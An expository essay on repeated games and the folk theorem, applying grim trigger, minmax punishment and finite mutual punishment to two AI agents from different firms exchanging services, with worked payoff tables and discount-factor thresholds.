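# Grim trigger, finite punishment and the folk theorem as models of cooperation among AI agents

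## Repeated games, discounting and credible threats

In a repeated game, the same players go through one interaction many times, and each can react to what the others did earlier. Economists use such games to explain how parties can cooperate without a court, because whoever cheats today may lose the other side's cooperation tomorrow. The central result is the folk theorem. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome, including cooperation, by threatening to punish whoever departs from it. The punishment may last forever, as under the rule called grim trigger, or stop after a set number of rounds. Either way, the threat must be one the punisher would carry out.

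The same theory can describe AI agents. Suppose two agents, working for different firms, exchange services every day. One cleans sales records for the other firm, and the other runs demand forecasts in return. No court hears disputes between them, and no platform holds back payment until both have delivered. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a bank's payments agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent settle payments on technical access alone. Neither agent can read the credit agreement between their companies at the time, and neither is on any legal register, so the law cannot readily tie it to the company behind it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that human societies often rely on an outside authority to enforce promises. For AI agents, according to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), people still need to build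 the institutions that would structure transactions and settle disputes.

Without such institutions, each agent can influence the other mainly by threatening to withhold future exchange. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) compared repetition to an enforcement mechanism because it can support outcomes that would need an enforceable contract if the players met only once.

### The stage game

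The stage game is the single interaction that the agents repeat. Each day the two agents choose simultaneously. Each can Cooperate (C) by delivering the full service or Defect (D) by sending something worthless that takes no effort. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

This two-action game is a prisoner's dilemma. The same payoffs appear in LSE's lecture handout *Repeated Games* and in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to Aumann's prize. The Academy specifies that the payoffs must capture everything that motivates a player. If they measured only money, a rational player might well cooperate out of concern for the other player's income.

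Defecting is strictly dominant, meaning that it yields more than cooperating whatever the other agent does. It yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A single meeting therefore has only one Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), in which both agents defect and get 1 each. If both cooperated, each would get 2.

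In this game an agent can hurt the other only by ceasing to cooperate. Some punishments go further and cost the punisher something too. A third action, Penalise (P), makes room for them. One might picture an agent flooding the other's interface with junk requests at its own expense. The three-action game that results is purely an illustration, and its payoffs do not come from any experiment or deployed system. The first number in each cell goes to the agent that chooses the row:

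| | Cooperate | Defect | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Penalise** | 0, −2 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |

Defect remains strictly dominant because it gives the row agent the highest payoff whatever the other agent does. Cooperating, defecting and penalising yield 2, 3 and 0 respectively against a cooperator, 0, 1 and −1 against a defector, and −2, −1 and −2 against a penaliser. So if the agents meet only once, mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium, and no agent would penalise.

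The third action changes how badly one agent can treat the other. The minmax value measures this as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. The others settle on their actions first, possibly by randomising, and the player anticipates them and picks the best reply. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, shows why randomising may be needed with the example of matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's coin. If the opponent has to choose heads or tails outright, a player who anticipates the choice can secure a payoff of 1, but an opponent who randomises holds the player to 0.

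Randomising makes no difference in the two running games because the best reply is always Defect. The minmax value is therefore a defector's payoff when the opponent chooses the most harmful action. In the two-action game that action is Defect, and the minmax value is 1, the same as the payoff in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. In the three-action game it is Penalise, and the minmax value is −1, two units below the one-shot Nash payoff.

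### Histories, strategies and the discounted average

A history is a record of what every player has done up to the present round. A strategy specifies an action for the first round and an action after every possible history, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce. Examples are "always defect" and tit for tat, under which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. These definitions assume that each agent observes the other's past actions perfectly, which is a strong assumption when the other agent is software on another firm's servers.

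To compare strategies, an agent needs a single number for an endless stream of payoffs. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. (What it would measure in a deployed AI agent is a separate matter.) If u_t is the payoff in round t, counting from zero, the discounted average payoff is

(1 − δ) Σ δ^t u_t = (1 − δ)(u_0 + δu_1 + δ²u_2 + …).

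The factor (1 − δ) makes the weights add up to one, so the average is on the same scale as the stage-game payoffs. An agent that gets 2 every day has an average of 2, whatever δ is. An agent with δ = 0.9 that gets 3 today and 2 on every later day has an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. As an agent becomes more patient and δ approaches 1, the effect of a single good day on its average shrinks toward zero.

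The stream must be endless, or at least have no known last round. Suppose both firms know the arrangement stops after day 30. On day 30 there is no future cooperation to protect, so both agents defect. Their actions on day 29 therefore cannot affect day 30, so they defect on day 29 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Constant defection is the only outcome consistent with this reasoning in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The LSE handout extends the result to any stage game with a single Nash equilibrium, which includes the three-action game. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language-model agents, also states that rational players can cooperate through repetition only if they do not know when it ends.

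### Credible threats and the one-shot deviation check

In a repeated game, as in a one-shot game, a Nash equilibrium requires each player's whole strategy to be a best reply to the others' strategies. But this requires a player's actions to be optimal only along the path that play actually takes. If a threat works, nobody triggers it, so a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the player making it would be foolish to carry out.

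Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which somebody has already cheated. As Aumann put it informally, a player who has to punish is still in equilibrium while punishing, with no incentive to do something else.

The one-shot deviation principle makes it manageable to check whether a set of strategies is subgame perfect, even though there are infinitely many histories and alternative plans. Under this principle, the strategies are subgame perfect if no player can gain, after any history, by deviating from their strategy once and then returning to it.

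If a plan of departures beats the prescribed strategy, then some single departure is also profitable. When the plan contains finitely many departures, we can replace the last one with the prescribed action. If the gain disappears, that departure was profitable by itself. If a gain remains, the plan has one fewer departure, and repeating the step eventually turns up a single profitable one. When the plan contains infinitely many departures, discounting gives payoffs far enough in the future so little weight that we can cut off the tail of the plan and keep at least half of the gain, which leaves a profitable plan with finitely many departures.

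Discounting is essential to that last step, as a one-player example in the LSE handout shows. A person chooses *a* or *b* forever and gets 1 if she chooses *a* infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* is a mistake, yet no single switch to *a* improves on it. *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) states the general condition that excludes such cases, "continuity at infinity", under which events in the distant future are relatively unimportant. Repeated games with discounting and bounded payoffs satisfy this condition.

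"Always defect" passes the check. After any history, an agent that cooperates once against a defector gets 0 instead of 1, and nothing changes afterwards. If both agents in the two-action game play tit for tat with δ = 0.9, each averages 2 as long as nobody defects. An agent that defects once and then returns to tit for tat gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, for an average of 3/(1 + δ), or about 1.58. Defecting every day would average 1.2. No pattern of defection does better than cooperating throughout, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

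Suppose the first agent cooperated yesterday and the second defected. Under tit for tat, the first agent must defect today, while the second copies yesterday's cooperation. The same alternation follows, and the first agent averages about 1.58. If the first agent instead cooperates today and then returns to tit for tat, both agents cooperate from today onwards, and it averages 2. Because the first agent does better by not retaliating, its threat to retaliate is not credible, and tit for tat is not subgame perfect at this level of patience.

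### The folk theorem

Repetition can sustain only average payoffs that meet two conditions. First, the payoffs must be feasible, meaning that players can produce them in the stage game, if necessary by moving among its outcomes over time or by letting a public random signal pick each day's outcome. Second, they must be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least their minmax value. A player who was getting less could do better by playing a best reply every day, so no equilibrium can give a player less than that value.

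For the two-action game, one can plot the set with the first agent's payoff on the horizontal axis and the second agent's on the vertical axis. The four outcomes of the stage game are at (1,1), (3,0), (2,2) and (0,3). Straight lines between them enclose a long, thin diamond, and every point in it is feasible. A vertical line and a horizontal line at 1 cut off its two ends, leaving a four-sided figure with corners at (1,1), (2.5,1), (2,2) and (1,2.5).

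According to the folk theorem, essentially every point in that figure is an equilibrium outcome if the players are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give a standard version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax value, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs, provided the players discount the future sufficiently little.

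In the 1950s, several game theorists conjectured that rational players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that went on long enough. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the name "folk theorem" to this folklore, while Rosenmüller, in *Folk Theorems*, attributes it to no one having explicitly claimed authorship. Aumann stated the result precisely and generally, and proved it, in 1959.

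The theorem covers steady cooperation at (2,2), but it also covers many less attractive outcomes. Suppose that the second agent defects on two days in every five while the first always cooperates. If both are very patient, the first averages about 1.2 and the second about 2.4. The first agent still gets more than the 1 it can guarantee itself, so the threat of a lower payoff can keep it cooperating. Aumann calls all such outcomes "cooperative" in the technical sense that no player can guarantee itself anything better. In the three-action game, the payoff each agent can guarantee itself drops to −1, so the theorem covers more outcomes. These include (0,0), which is worse for both agents than defecting every day regardless of history.

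The theorem therefore shows which outcomes can be equilibria, but it does not predict which equilibrium two agents will reach, or whether they will reach one. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the two-action game however patient the agents are, and if each expects the other to defect, neither has a reason to cooperate. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier research on repeated games. In that research, high cooperation required that cooperation could be an equilibrium, but it also depended on players' experience and their beliefs about each other's strategies.

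The version above also guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. In its proof, the other players respond to a deviation by holding the deviator to the minmax value forever, and Fudenberg and Maskin point out that carrying out this punishment may not be in their interest. In the two-action game the punisher loses nothing by punishing, because defecting is already the best reply to a defector. In the three-action game an agent that penalises a defector gets −1 a day, when it could get 1 by defecting.

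## Permanent punishment: when grim trigger is credible and when it is not

Grim trigger is any rule that follows the agreed path of play until someone deviates and then punishes forever. Textbooks give this name to slightly different rules, so they can correctly reach different conclusions about whether the threat is credible. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a Northwestern University handout, describes its version as "not subgame perfect as given". Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, presents his version as a simple perfect equilibrium of the same kind of game.

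The most important difference is the punishment. Under Nash reversion, the players return to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In both running games, this means both agents defect every day. Under permanent minmax punishment, the others hold the deviator to the minmax value forever, however much this lowers their own payoffs. The two punishments are the same in the two-action game. In the three-action game, Nash reversion means choosing Defect forever, which is credible, while minmax punishment means choosing Penalise forever, which is not.

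### Returning to mutual defection for good

Suppose both agents cooperate until either of them defects, after which both defect forever. Let R be the daily payoff from mutual cooperation, T the lone defector's payoff and P the payoff from mutual defection (not the action Penalise). An agent that keeps cooperating averages R. An agent that defects today gets T once and P on every later day. Cooperating is at least as good if

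R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the two-action game, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. An agent with δ = 0.4 would average 2.2 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so the threat does not deter it. Whether defecting pays does not depend on when the agent does it, because waiting shrinks the gain and the later loss by the same factor.

The previous check covers histories in which everyone has cooperated so far. In every other history somebody has already defected, and each agent expects the other to defect every day, whatever it does. An agent that cooperates once gets 0 instead of 1 and changes nothing afterwards, so it prefers to keep defecting, however patient it is. These two checks cover all histories, so by the one-shot deviation principle the strategies are subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 1/2.

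Tit for tat failed the second check at δ = 0.9 because an agent could restore cooperation by not retaliating. Under grim trigger, an agent cannot restore cooperation alone, so it loses nothing by punishing.

The argument extends to any stage game and any number of players. Suppose the target payoffs give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain those payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium by threatening to revert to that Nash equilibrium forever. Economists credit this theorem to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). According to Fudenberg and Maskin, Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria, but the strategies he proposed are also subgame perfect.

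*CoopEval* relies on the same construction to prove that repetition can support cooperation among rational agents. Its proof checks the same two kinds of history. The benchmark includes four games, and the threshold formula gives a different patience requirement for each:

| Game in *CoopEval* | Cooperation (R) | Best deviation (T) | Stage-game equilibrium (P) | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
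| Traveler's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Public goods, three players | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trust game, second player | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers choose prices between $2 and $5, and the one with the lower price takes business from the other. Undercutting by a dollar gains little and a price war costs a lot, so even fairly impatient agents can sustain the high price. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest more money with the second, who decides whether to share the returns. The first player has no reason to defect, so the threshold for cooperation depends only on the second player, who can double its payoff for one round by keeping everything.

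*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for any number of players. Each player's δ must be at least the gap between its best possible payoff and its target payoff, divided by the gap between its best possible payoff and its payoff in the punishing equilibrium. Players who get little from the arrangement therefore need more patience. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, applies the simpler formula. The payoffs in that study give a threshold of 0.35. The chance of another round, which works like δ, is 0.8, so grim trigger can support cooperation.

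In the two-action game, no punishment scheme can sustain mutual cooperation when δ is below 1/2. If both agents cooperate today, each gives up the extra payoff of 1 it could have had by defecting. No punishment can push a defector below its minmax value of 1, so to make cooperating worthwhile, each agent must expect an average payoff of at least 1 + (1 − δ)/δ from tomorrow onwards. When δ is below 1/2, that is more than 2, and the agents cannot both average more than 2 in this game. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, below which the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

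### A trigger that overlooks one's own defection

The grim trigger in the Northwestern handout also threatens permanent defection, but it is not subgame perfect because each player reacts to the other's defections and not to its own. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, calls this version "naïve" grim trigger.

Suppose the second agent defected yesterday while the first cooperated, so the first agent now defects forever. The second agent has never seen the first one defect, so under its rule it cooperates today and starts defecting only tomorrow. It would get 0 today and 1 on every later day, an average of δ. If it also defects today, it averages 1. The second agent therefore does better by breaking its rule at any δ below 1.

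The first agent's threat is still credible here, but the rule requires the defector to cooperate with an agent that is certain to defect. Rasmusen's version avoids this problem by making any player's defection the trigger, so even the player who defected first keeps defecting. With that change, the Northwestern handout also finds grim trigger subgame perfect for δ ≥ 1/2. A developer programming this rule into an agent would have to make it check its own past actions as well as its partner's.

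### Holding a deviator to the minmax value forever

In the three-action game, Nash reversion leaves a deviator with a payoff of 1 a day, although the other agent could limit the deviator to −1. The Nash-equilibrium version of the folk theorem, Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem A, relies on the harsher punishment to sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax values.

The proof constructs strategies in which everyone plays actions that produce the target payoffs, using a public random signal if necessary. If a single player deviates, the others hold that player to its minmax value forever. The strategies can ignore simultaneous deviations by several players because a Nash equilibrium only has to rule out gains from deviating alone.

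Let v be a player's target payoff, m its minmax value and M the highest payoff it could get in any single round. By deviating, the player gets at most M once and at most m afterwards. If the players repeat the same actions every round, deviating does not pay as long as

v ≥ (1 − δ)M + δm, or δ ≥ (M − v)/(M − m).

Because v is strictly greater than m, the right-hand side is below 1, and a patient enough player meets the condition. If v equalled m, the bound would be 1, which no player who discounts the future can reach. Each player has its own bound, and δ must satisfy the highest one. When the target actions vary from round toround, a player sometimes has to accept a low payoff in one round to get the target average. That can change the exact bound, but a permanent loss of v − m still outweighs any single round's gain once δ is close enough to 1.

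For mutual cooperation in the three-action game, M is 3, v is 2 and m is −1, so the threat deters defection when δ is at least 1/4. At δ = 0.3, an agent that defects and is then penalised permanently averages 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 it gets by cooperating. Under Nash reversion it would average 2.4, so it would defect.

Now suppose the second agent defects anyway. The first agent is supposed to penalise it every day, for a daily payoff of −1, when defecting would earn 1. The second agent will keep defecting whether or not it is punished, so the first agent gains by skipping a day's punishment and loses nothing later. The threat is therefore not credible at any δ. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8*, describes such punishments as "unrelenting" and warns that they may leave the punishers much worse off.

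Capitaine and colleagues note that minmax punishments require an incentive for the punishers to continue. In this game, threatening to punish the first agent for giving up cannot make it punish *permanently*. It is already averaging −1, its own minmax value, so no further threat can hold it below that. Breaking off the punishment is always better for it, because it gets 1 by defecting today and can secure at least −1 a day afterwards, whatever the other agent does.

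The strategies of Theorem A pass the test in the two-action game, where a player loses no payoff by punishing a defector. Xu's notes show that a small change to the proof gives Friedman's theorem. A Nash equilibrium of the stage game replaces the minmax punishment, so the target payoffs must exceed that equilibrium's payoffs.

### What the credible version gives up

Friedman's theorem covers fewer outcomes than Theorem A whenever the other players can force a player's payoff below what it gets in the stage-game equilibrium. In the three-action game, Nash reversion cannot support any outcome that gives either agent a payoff below 1.

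In the lopsided arrangement described earlier, the first agent always cooperates, the second defects on 40% of days, and the first averages 1.2. If a public signal picks the days of defection, Nash reversion can hold the first agent to this arrangement only when δ is at least 5/6, because the agent has so little to lose. If the second agent defects on 80% of days, the first averages only 0.4. Permanent mutual defection would then be an improvement for the first agent, so it no longer works as a threat. The threat of permanent penalising, if the first agent believed it, would sustain the 80% arrangement when δ is at least 5/12. It may not matter much that Nash reversion cannot sustain outcomes this lopsided.

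Permanent punishment can also fail to sustain outcomes that both agents like. When δ is at least 1/4 but below 1/2, Nash reversion is too mild to sustain mutual cooperation, and a permanent punishment severe enough to do so is not credible. Finite punishment can work in this range, because the return to cooperation afterwards gives the punisher a reason to accept the losses from punishing.

How much these limits matter depends on the stage game. Debraj Ray's lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2006) give an example in which they do not matter. Firms set prices, and the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market. In the stage-game equilibrium all firms earn zero profit, which is also their minmax value, so Nash reversion is the worst punishment possible. If n firms share the market at a high price, Nash reversion sustains that price when the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold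 is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

Firms that choose quantities instead of prices earn more in the stage-game equilibrium than their minmax value. In Ray's simplified example, two firms earn 10 each if both keep output low, while a firm that deviates earns 15 for one round. The stage-game equilibrium gives each firm 7, and the minmax value is 0. Nash reversion sustains low output when δ is at least 5/8. By the Theorem A formula, a believed threat of permanent minmax punishment would do so when δ is at least 1/3. Fudenberg and Maskin mention the Stackelberg outcome as another that Friedman's theorem cannot guarantee in such markets. One firm produces as though it had moved first and claimed a large share of the market, and the other cuts back and earns less than in the stage-game equilibrium.

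### Punishment written into code

These tests of credibility assume that a punisher decides each round whether to continue, but software need not work that way. A firm could deploy an agent that punishes forever after a single defection, at −1 a day, whether or not this served the firm.

Rasmusen points out that letting players commit at the start to a strategy for the whole game is the same as allowing equilibria that are not perfect. If neither firm could ever change its agent, and both knew this, Theorem A would apply as it stands and cooperation would hold for any δ of at least 1/4.

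The owner can usually alter the agent, and would want to after a defection, because replacing the penalising agent with one that always defects raises the owner's payoff from −1 to 1 a day. The other firm can work this out in advance, so the harder the code is to change, the more credible the threat. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of research on pricing software, similarly concludes that pricing algorithms can act as commitment devices and make threats of costly punishment credible if firms find the algorithms costly or slow enough to change.

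*Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models a commitment that is only temporary. Sellers can revise their algorithms, but less often than prices change, and between revisions the algorithms react mechanically to each other. The main result is that some collusion is inevitable.

In the three-action game, a brief commitment deters defection almost as well as a permanent one. Suppose the owner needs one day to replace the code, so the penalising agent runs for a single day before an always-defecting agent takes over. A defector then gets 3 on the day it defects, −1 the next day and 1 on every day after that. This deters defection when δ is at least about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if the owner can switch immediately and 0.25 if it can never switch. The owner must, however, be unable to intervene on that first day of punishment, when it would already prefer to.

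The other firm must also know about the code, or the threat cannot influence what it does. *Program games* are the extreme case, in which each program can read the other's source code before acting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games in 2004. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that, in practice, the other side may be unable to inspect the code fully, and the owner may modify it after the inspection. Both obstacles apply to the two service agents, since each runs on its own firm's servers.

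Experiments with people give some evidence that delegation works as commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural studies in which participants handed their decisions to autonomous agents. Delegating prevented them from changing course during the game, which limited emotional reactions to what others did. A firm that can update its agent overnight is much less committed than those participants were.

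A commitment strong enough to make the threat work would also bind the owner after a false alarm, so misreading one delivery could set off endless penalties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) accepts that willingness to punish defectors is often critical to cooperation, but considers vengefulness a crude tool for this and favours punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary losses.

Under Nash reversion, neither owner gains by changing its agent alone, so locked code isn't needed to stop one owner from backing out. But the two owners still have a reason to intervene together, because their agents are getting 1 a day each and would get 2 each if the owners agreed to forget the defection and start again. Slantchev mentions "renegotiation proofness", a stricter requirement on equilibria that addresses this problem and allows fewer outcomes. If a firm expects the owners to reset their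 agents after one day of mutual defection, its agent gains 1 by defecting today and loses 1 tomorrow. Since tomorrow counts for less than today, the agent gains overall from defecting at every δ below 1.

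## Finite punishment between two agents

A finite punishment can be credible where a permanent one is not, because the agents resume cooperation only after the punisher has carried out its part of the punishment. The punishment must still last long enough to cancel the deviator's gain.

### When only the long-run average counts

Early proofs that finite punishments can work left out discounting. In 1976, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Ariel Rubinstein, proved a folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium among players who care only about their average payoff over an endless future.

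Players follow the target path until someone deviates. The others then hold the deviator to its minmax value just long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, and everyone returns to the path. The others also punish any player who fails to carry out a punishment, including one who fails to punish a non-punisher, and so on indefinitely.

In the three-action game, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. If the other agent punishes it the next day, the defector's best reply is to defect, which gives it −1, or 3 less than mutual cooperation. One day of punishment is therefore enough to outweigh the gain. The punisher also gets −1 instead of 2 that day, which lowers its average payoff by 0.003 over a thousand days and by 0.000003 over a million. This loss approaches zero as the number of days grows. *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) notes more generally that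 the length of a punishment can vary with the deviation but stay finite, so it doesn't affect the long-run payoff.

A single defection likewise does not raise an agent's average payoff. Only defecting infinitely often could raise it, and the punishments cancel that gain. If the agent defected every other day and the other agent punished it on the days between, its average payoff would be 1.

When finite losses don't count, an agent has no reason to prefer punishing to not punishing. Rubinstein also considered a stricter standard, the overtaking criterion, under which a player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Finite losses count under this criterion, so an agent needs the threat of being punished itself to make it punish. In the three-action game, an agent that defects when it should penalise gets 1 instead of −1, a gain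 of 2. If the other agent then penalises it for a day, it loses 3. One day of punishment is again enough, and the same holds for every further threat against an agent that fails to punish.

### Punishments that have to keep growing

The construction can still work when agents discount future payoffs. In the three-action game, a punisher that abandons the punishment gains 2 today and loses 3 tomorrow, so one-day punishments work whenever the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. They work because punishing lowers an agent's payoff no more than being punished does.

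Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which punishing costs more. They label the two actions C and D, but D is nothing like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, since it lowers both players' payoffs:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player can hold the other's payoff to 0 by choosing D, so 0 is the minmax value. The punisher gets −2 a round while doing this, because the other player's best reply is C. Fudenberg and Maskin call this "self-laceration".

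Suppose a public signal tells both players to choose C in three rounds out of four, on average, and D in the rest. Each player's average payoff is 0.5. Both would prefer to choose C every time, and mutual C is also the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game. But the folk theorem covers every feasible outcome above the minmax values, including wasteful ones like this.

When the signal calls for D, a player can choose C and get 0 instead of −1. To deter this gain of 1, the other player must hold the deviator to 0 for t rounds, at a cost to the deviator of 0.5 a round. The punishment is long enough if

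δ + δ² + … + δ^t ≥ 2.

The punisher now faces t rounds at −2, each of them 2.5 below its usual average. If it gives up immediately, it gets 1 today, which is 0.5 above that average, and then 0 for however many rounds its own punishment lasts. Call that number s. The punisher carries on only if

δ + δ² + … + δ^s ≥ 5(1 + δ + … + δ^(t−1)) + 1.

Without discounting, s must be slightly more than five times t. The player who carries out the s-round punishment needs a threat about five times longer still. Players who don't discount can always extend the sequence. With discounting, the left-hand side can never exceed δ/(1 − δ), however long the punishment lasts, so the sequence eventually breaks down. The table gives the shortest punishment that works at each level:

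| Target of the punishment | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original deviator | 3 rounds | 3 rounds | 3 rounds |
| A player who fails to punish the deviator | 32 | 18 | 17 |
| A player who fails to punish that non-punisher | No length works | 187 | 90 |
| One level further | – | No length works | 566 |
| Two levels further | – | – | No length works |

The first level requires δ above 0.667. Adding the second raises the requirement to about 0.938, the third to about 0.988 and the fourth to about 0.998. Fudenberg and Maskin show that these lower bounds converge to 1. Since the construction requires every level, it fails for any player who discounts at all.

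### Punishing each other at the same time

Fudenberg and Maskin's repair for two players, their Theorem 1, replaces the endless sequence with a single punishment in which both players take part:

1. Both players follow the target path as long as neither deviates.
2. After any deviation, both play their minmax actions against each other for n rounds.
3. If either deviates during those rounds, the count starts again.
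4. After n rounds without a deviation, both return to the target path.

To check these strategies, let v be a player's target payoff, m its minmax value and M its highest possible payoff in one round, as before. Let w be what the player gets in a round when both minmax each other. Since the player is then busy harming the other instead of choosing its own best reply, w is often below m and never above it. A player at the start of the punishment can expect an average of

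p = (1 − δ^n)w + δ^n v.

An agent that deviates from the target path gets at most M once and p afterwards, so it gains nothing by deviating if v ≥ (1 − δ)M + δp.

A player who deviates during the punishment gets at most m in that round, because the other player is still minmaxing it, and the n rounds then start again. Its average payoff is therefore at most (1 − δ)m + δp. Complying gives it p, which is at least as much if p ≥ m. Later in the punishment, fewer bad rounds remain, so the player would lose even more by restarting the count.

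So p must be low enough to deter deviations from the path but no lower than the minmax value m. When δ is close to 1, each extra round lowers p only slightly, so the players can make the punishment long enough to deter deviations without pushing p below m. Fudenberg and Maskin use this argument to prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above their minmax values in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

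The repair works in the paper's own example. After a deviation, both players choose D for one round and get −1 each instead of their usual 0.5. A player who chooses C when the signal or the punishment requires D can gain 1 in that round, but then loses 1.5 in the next. One round of mutual punishment therefore sustains the arrangement whenever δ is at least 2/3, whereas the older construction could not sustain it at any δ below 1.

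One strategy in the three-action game is for both agents to penalise each other for one day after any deviation and then cooperate again. An agent that defects during cooperation gets 3 instead of 2 that day and −2 instead of 2 the next, so it gains 1 and loses 4δ. An agent that defects during the punishment gets −1 instead of −2, which is also a gain of 1, but the punishment then runs for another day and it again loses 4δ. In both cases, defecting brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/4.

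Permanent Nash reversion, a credible threat to defect forever, can sustain cooperation in this game only if δ is at least 1/2. One day of mutual penalising can also sustain it when δ is between 1/4 and 1/2. No punishment can sustain constant cooperation when δ is below 1/4, because an agent would defect even if it expected to receive its minmax value of −1 forever afterwards.

The offender also penalises the agent it has just cheated because this reduces the punisher's temptation to stop. If the offender defected instead, the punisher could raise its payoff from −1 to 1 by no longer penalising. When the offender penalises too, stopping raises the punisher's payoff only from −2 to −1. Mutual penalising therefore works from δ = 1/4 upwards, while one-sided penalising for a day needs a δ of at least 2/3.

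A punishment can be too long. In this game p is 4δ^n − 2, and it must be at least −1. At δ = 0.9, any length from 1 to 13 days works. With 14 days, an agent would do better to defect every day and accept the other's penalties than to carry out the mutual punishment. At δ = 0.4, only a one-day punishment works.

Finite punishment can also enforce the arrangement in which the second agent defects on 80% of days, which Nash reversion cannot sustain. One day of mutual penalising lowers the first agent's payoff from its average of 0.4 to −2. This loss of 2.4 outweighs its gain of 1 from disobeying if δ is at least 5/12, the same threshold as for a believed threat of permanent penalising. The second agent would lose more, since it averages 2.8.

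Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, prove that requiring threats to be credible rules out no payoffs at a fixed δ if, for each player, some subgame-perfect equilibrium holds that player to exactly its minmax value. Players can then replace any threat that is not credible with the equilibrium that is worst for the deviator. The three-action game has such an equilibrium at every δ of at least 1/4. In it, after each day of mutual penalising, a public signal ends the punishment with probability (1 − δ)/(3δ) and otherwise extends it by a day. At δ = 0.5, this probability is 1/3, and each agent averages exactly −1 from the start of the punishment.

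The minmax punishments in both running games don't involve randomising. In other games, a punisher may have to choose between actions at random, which complicates punishment because the other player sees only the action that results. Theorem 1 initially assumes that players can observe the randomisation itself. Fudenberg and Maskin later drop this assumption by adjusting future payoffs so that the punisher is indifferent between the actions.

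Such adjustments usually depend on the exact value of δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ, and concludes that this requirement makes randomised actions difficult to enforce. The requirement can also shrink the set of payoffs that players can sustain, even when they observe each other's actions perfectly. One day of mutual penalising avoids this difficulty because the same strategies are in equilibrium at every δ from 1/4 upwards.

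### How long mutual defection has to last

Agents in the two-action game cannot penalise each other, so their harshest punishment is to defect. Suppose that after a defection, both agents defect for n days and then cooperate again. The defector gains 1 on the first day and loses 1 on each of the next n days, so the threat deters it if

δ + δ² + … + δ^n ≥ 1.

The punishment is credible at any δ because, as under grim trigger, an agent that cooperates alone loses 1 and does not bring cooperation back any sooner. Unlike mutual penalising, this punishment therefore needs no rule that restarts the count. The last column shows what each agent would average from the start of the punishment if δ were 0.9:

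| Days of mutual defection | Lowest δ that deters defection | Average from the start of the punishment (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None below 1 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.519 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.5002 | 1.35 |
| Forever | 0.5 | 1.00 |

A one-day punishment never deters defection, so owners who reset their agents after one day would invite further defections. Waiting two days would deter any agent with a δ of at least 0.618.

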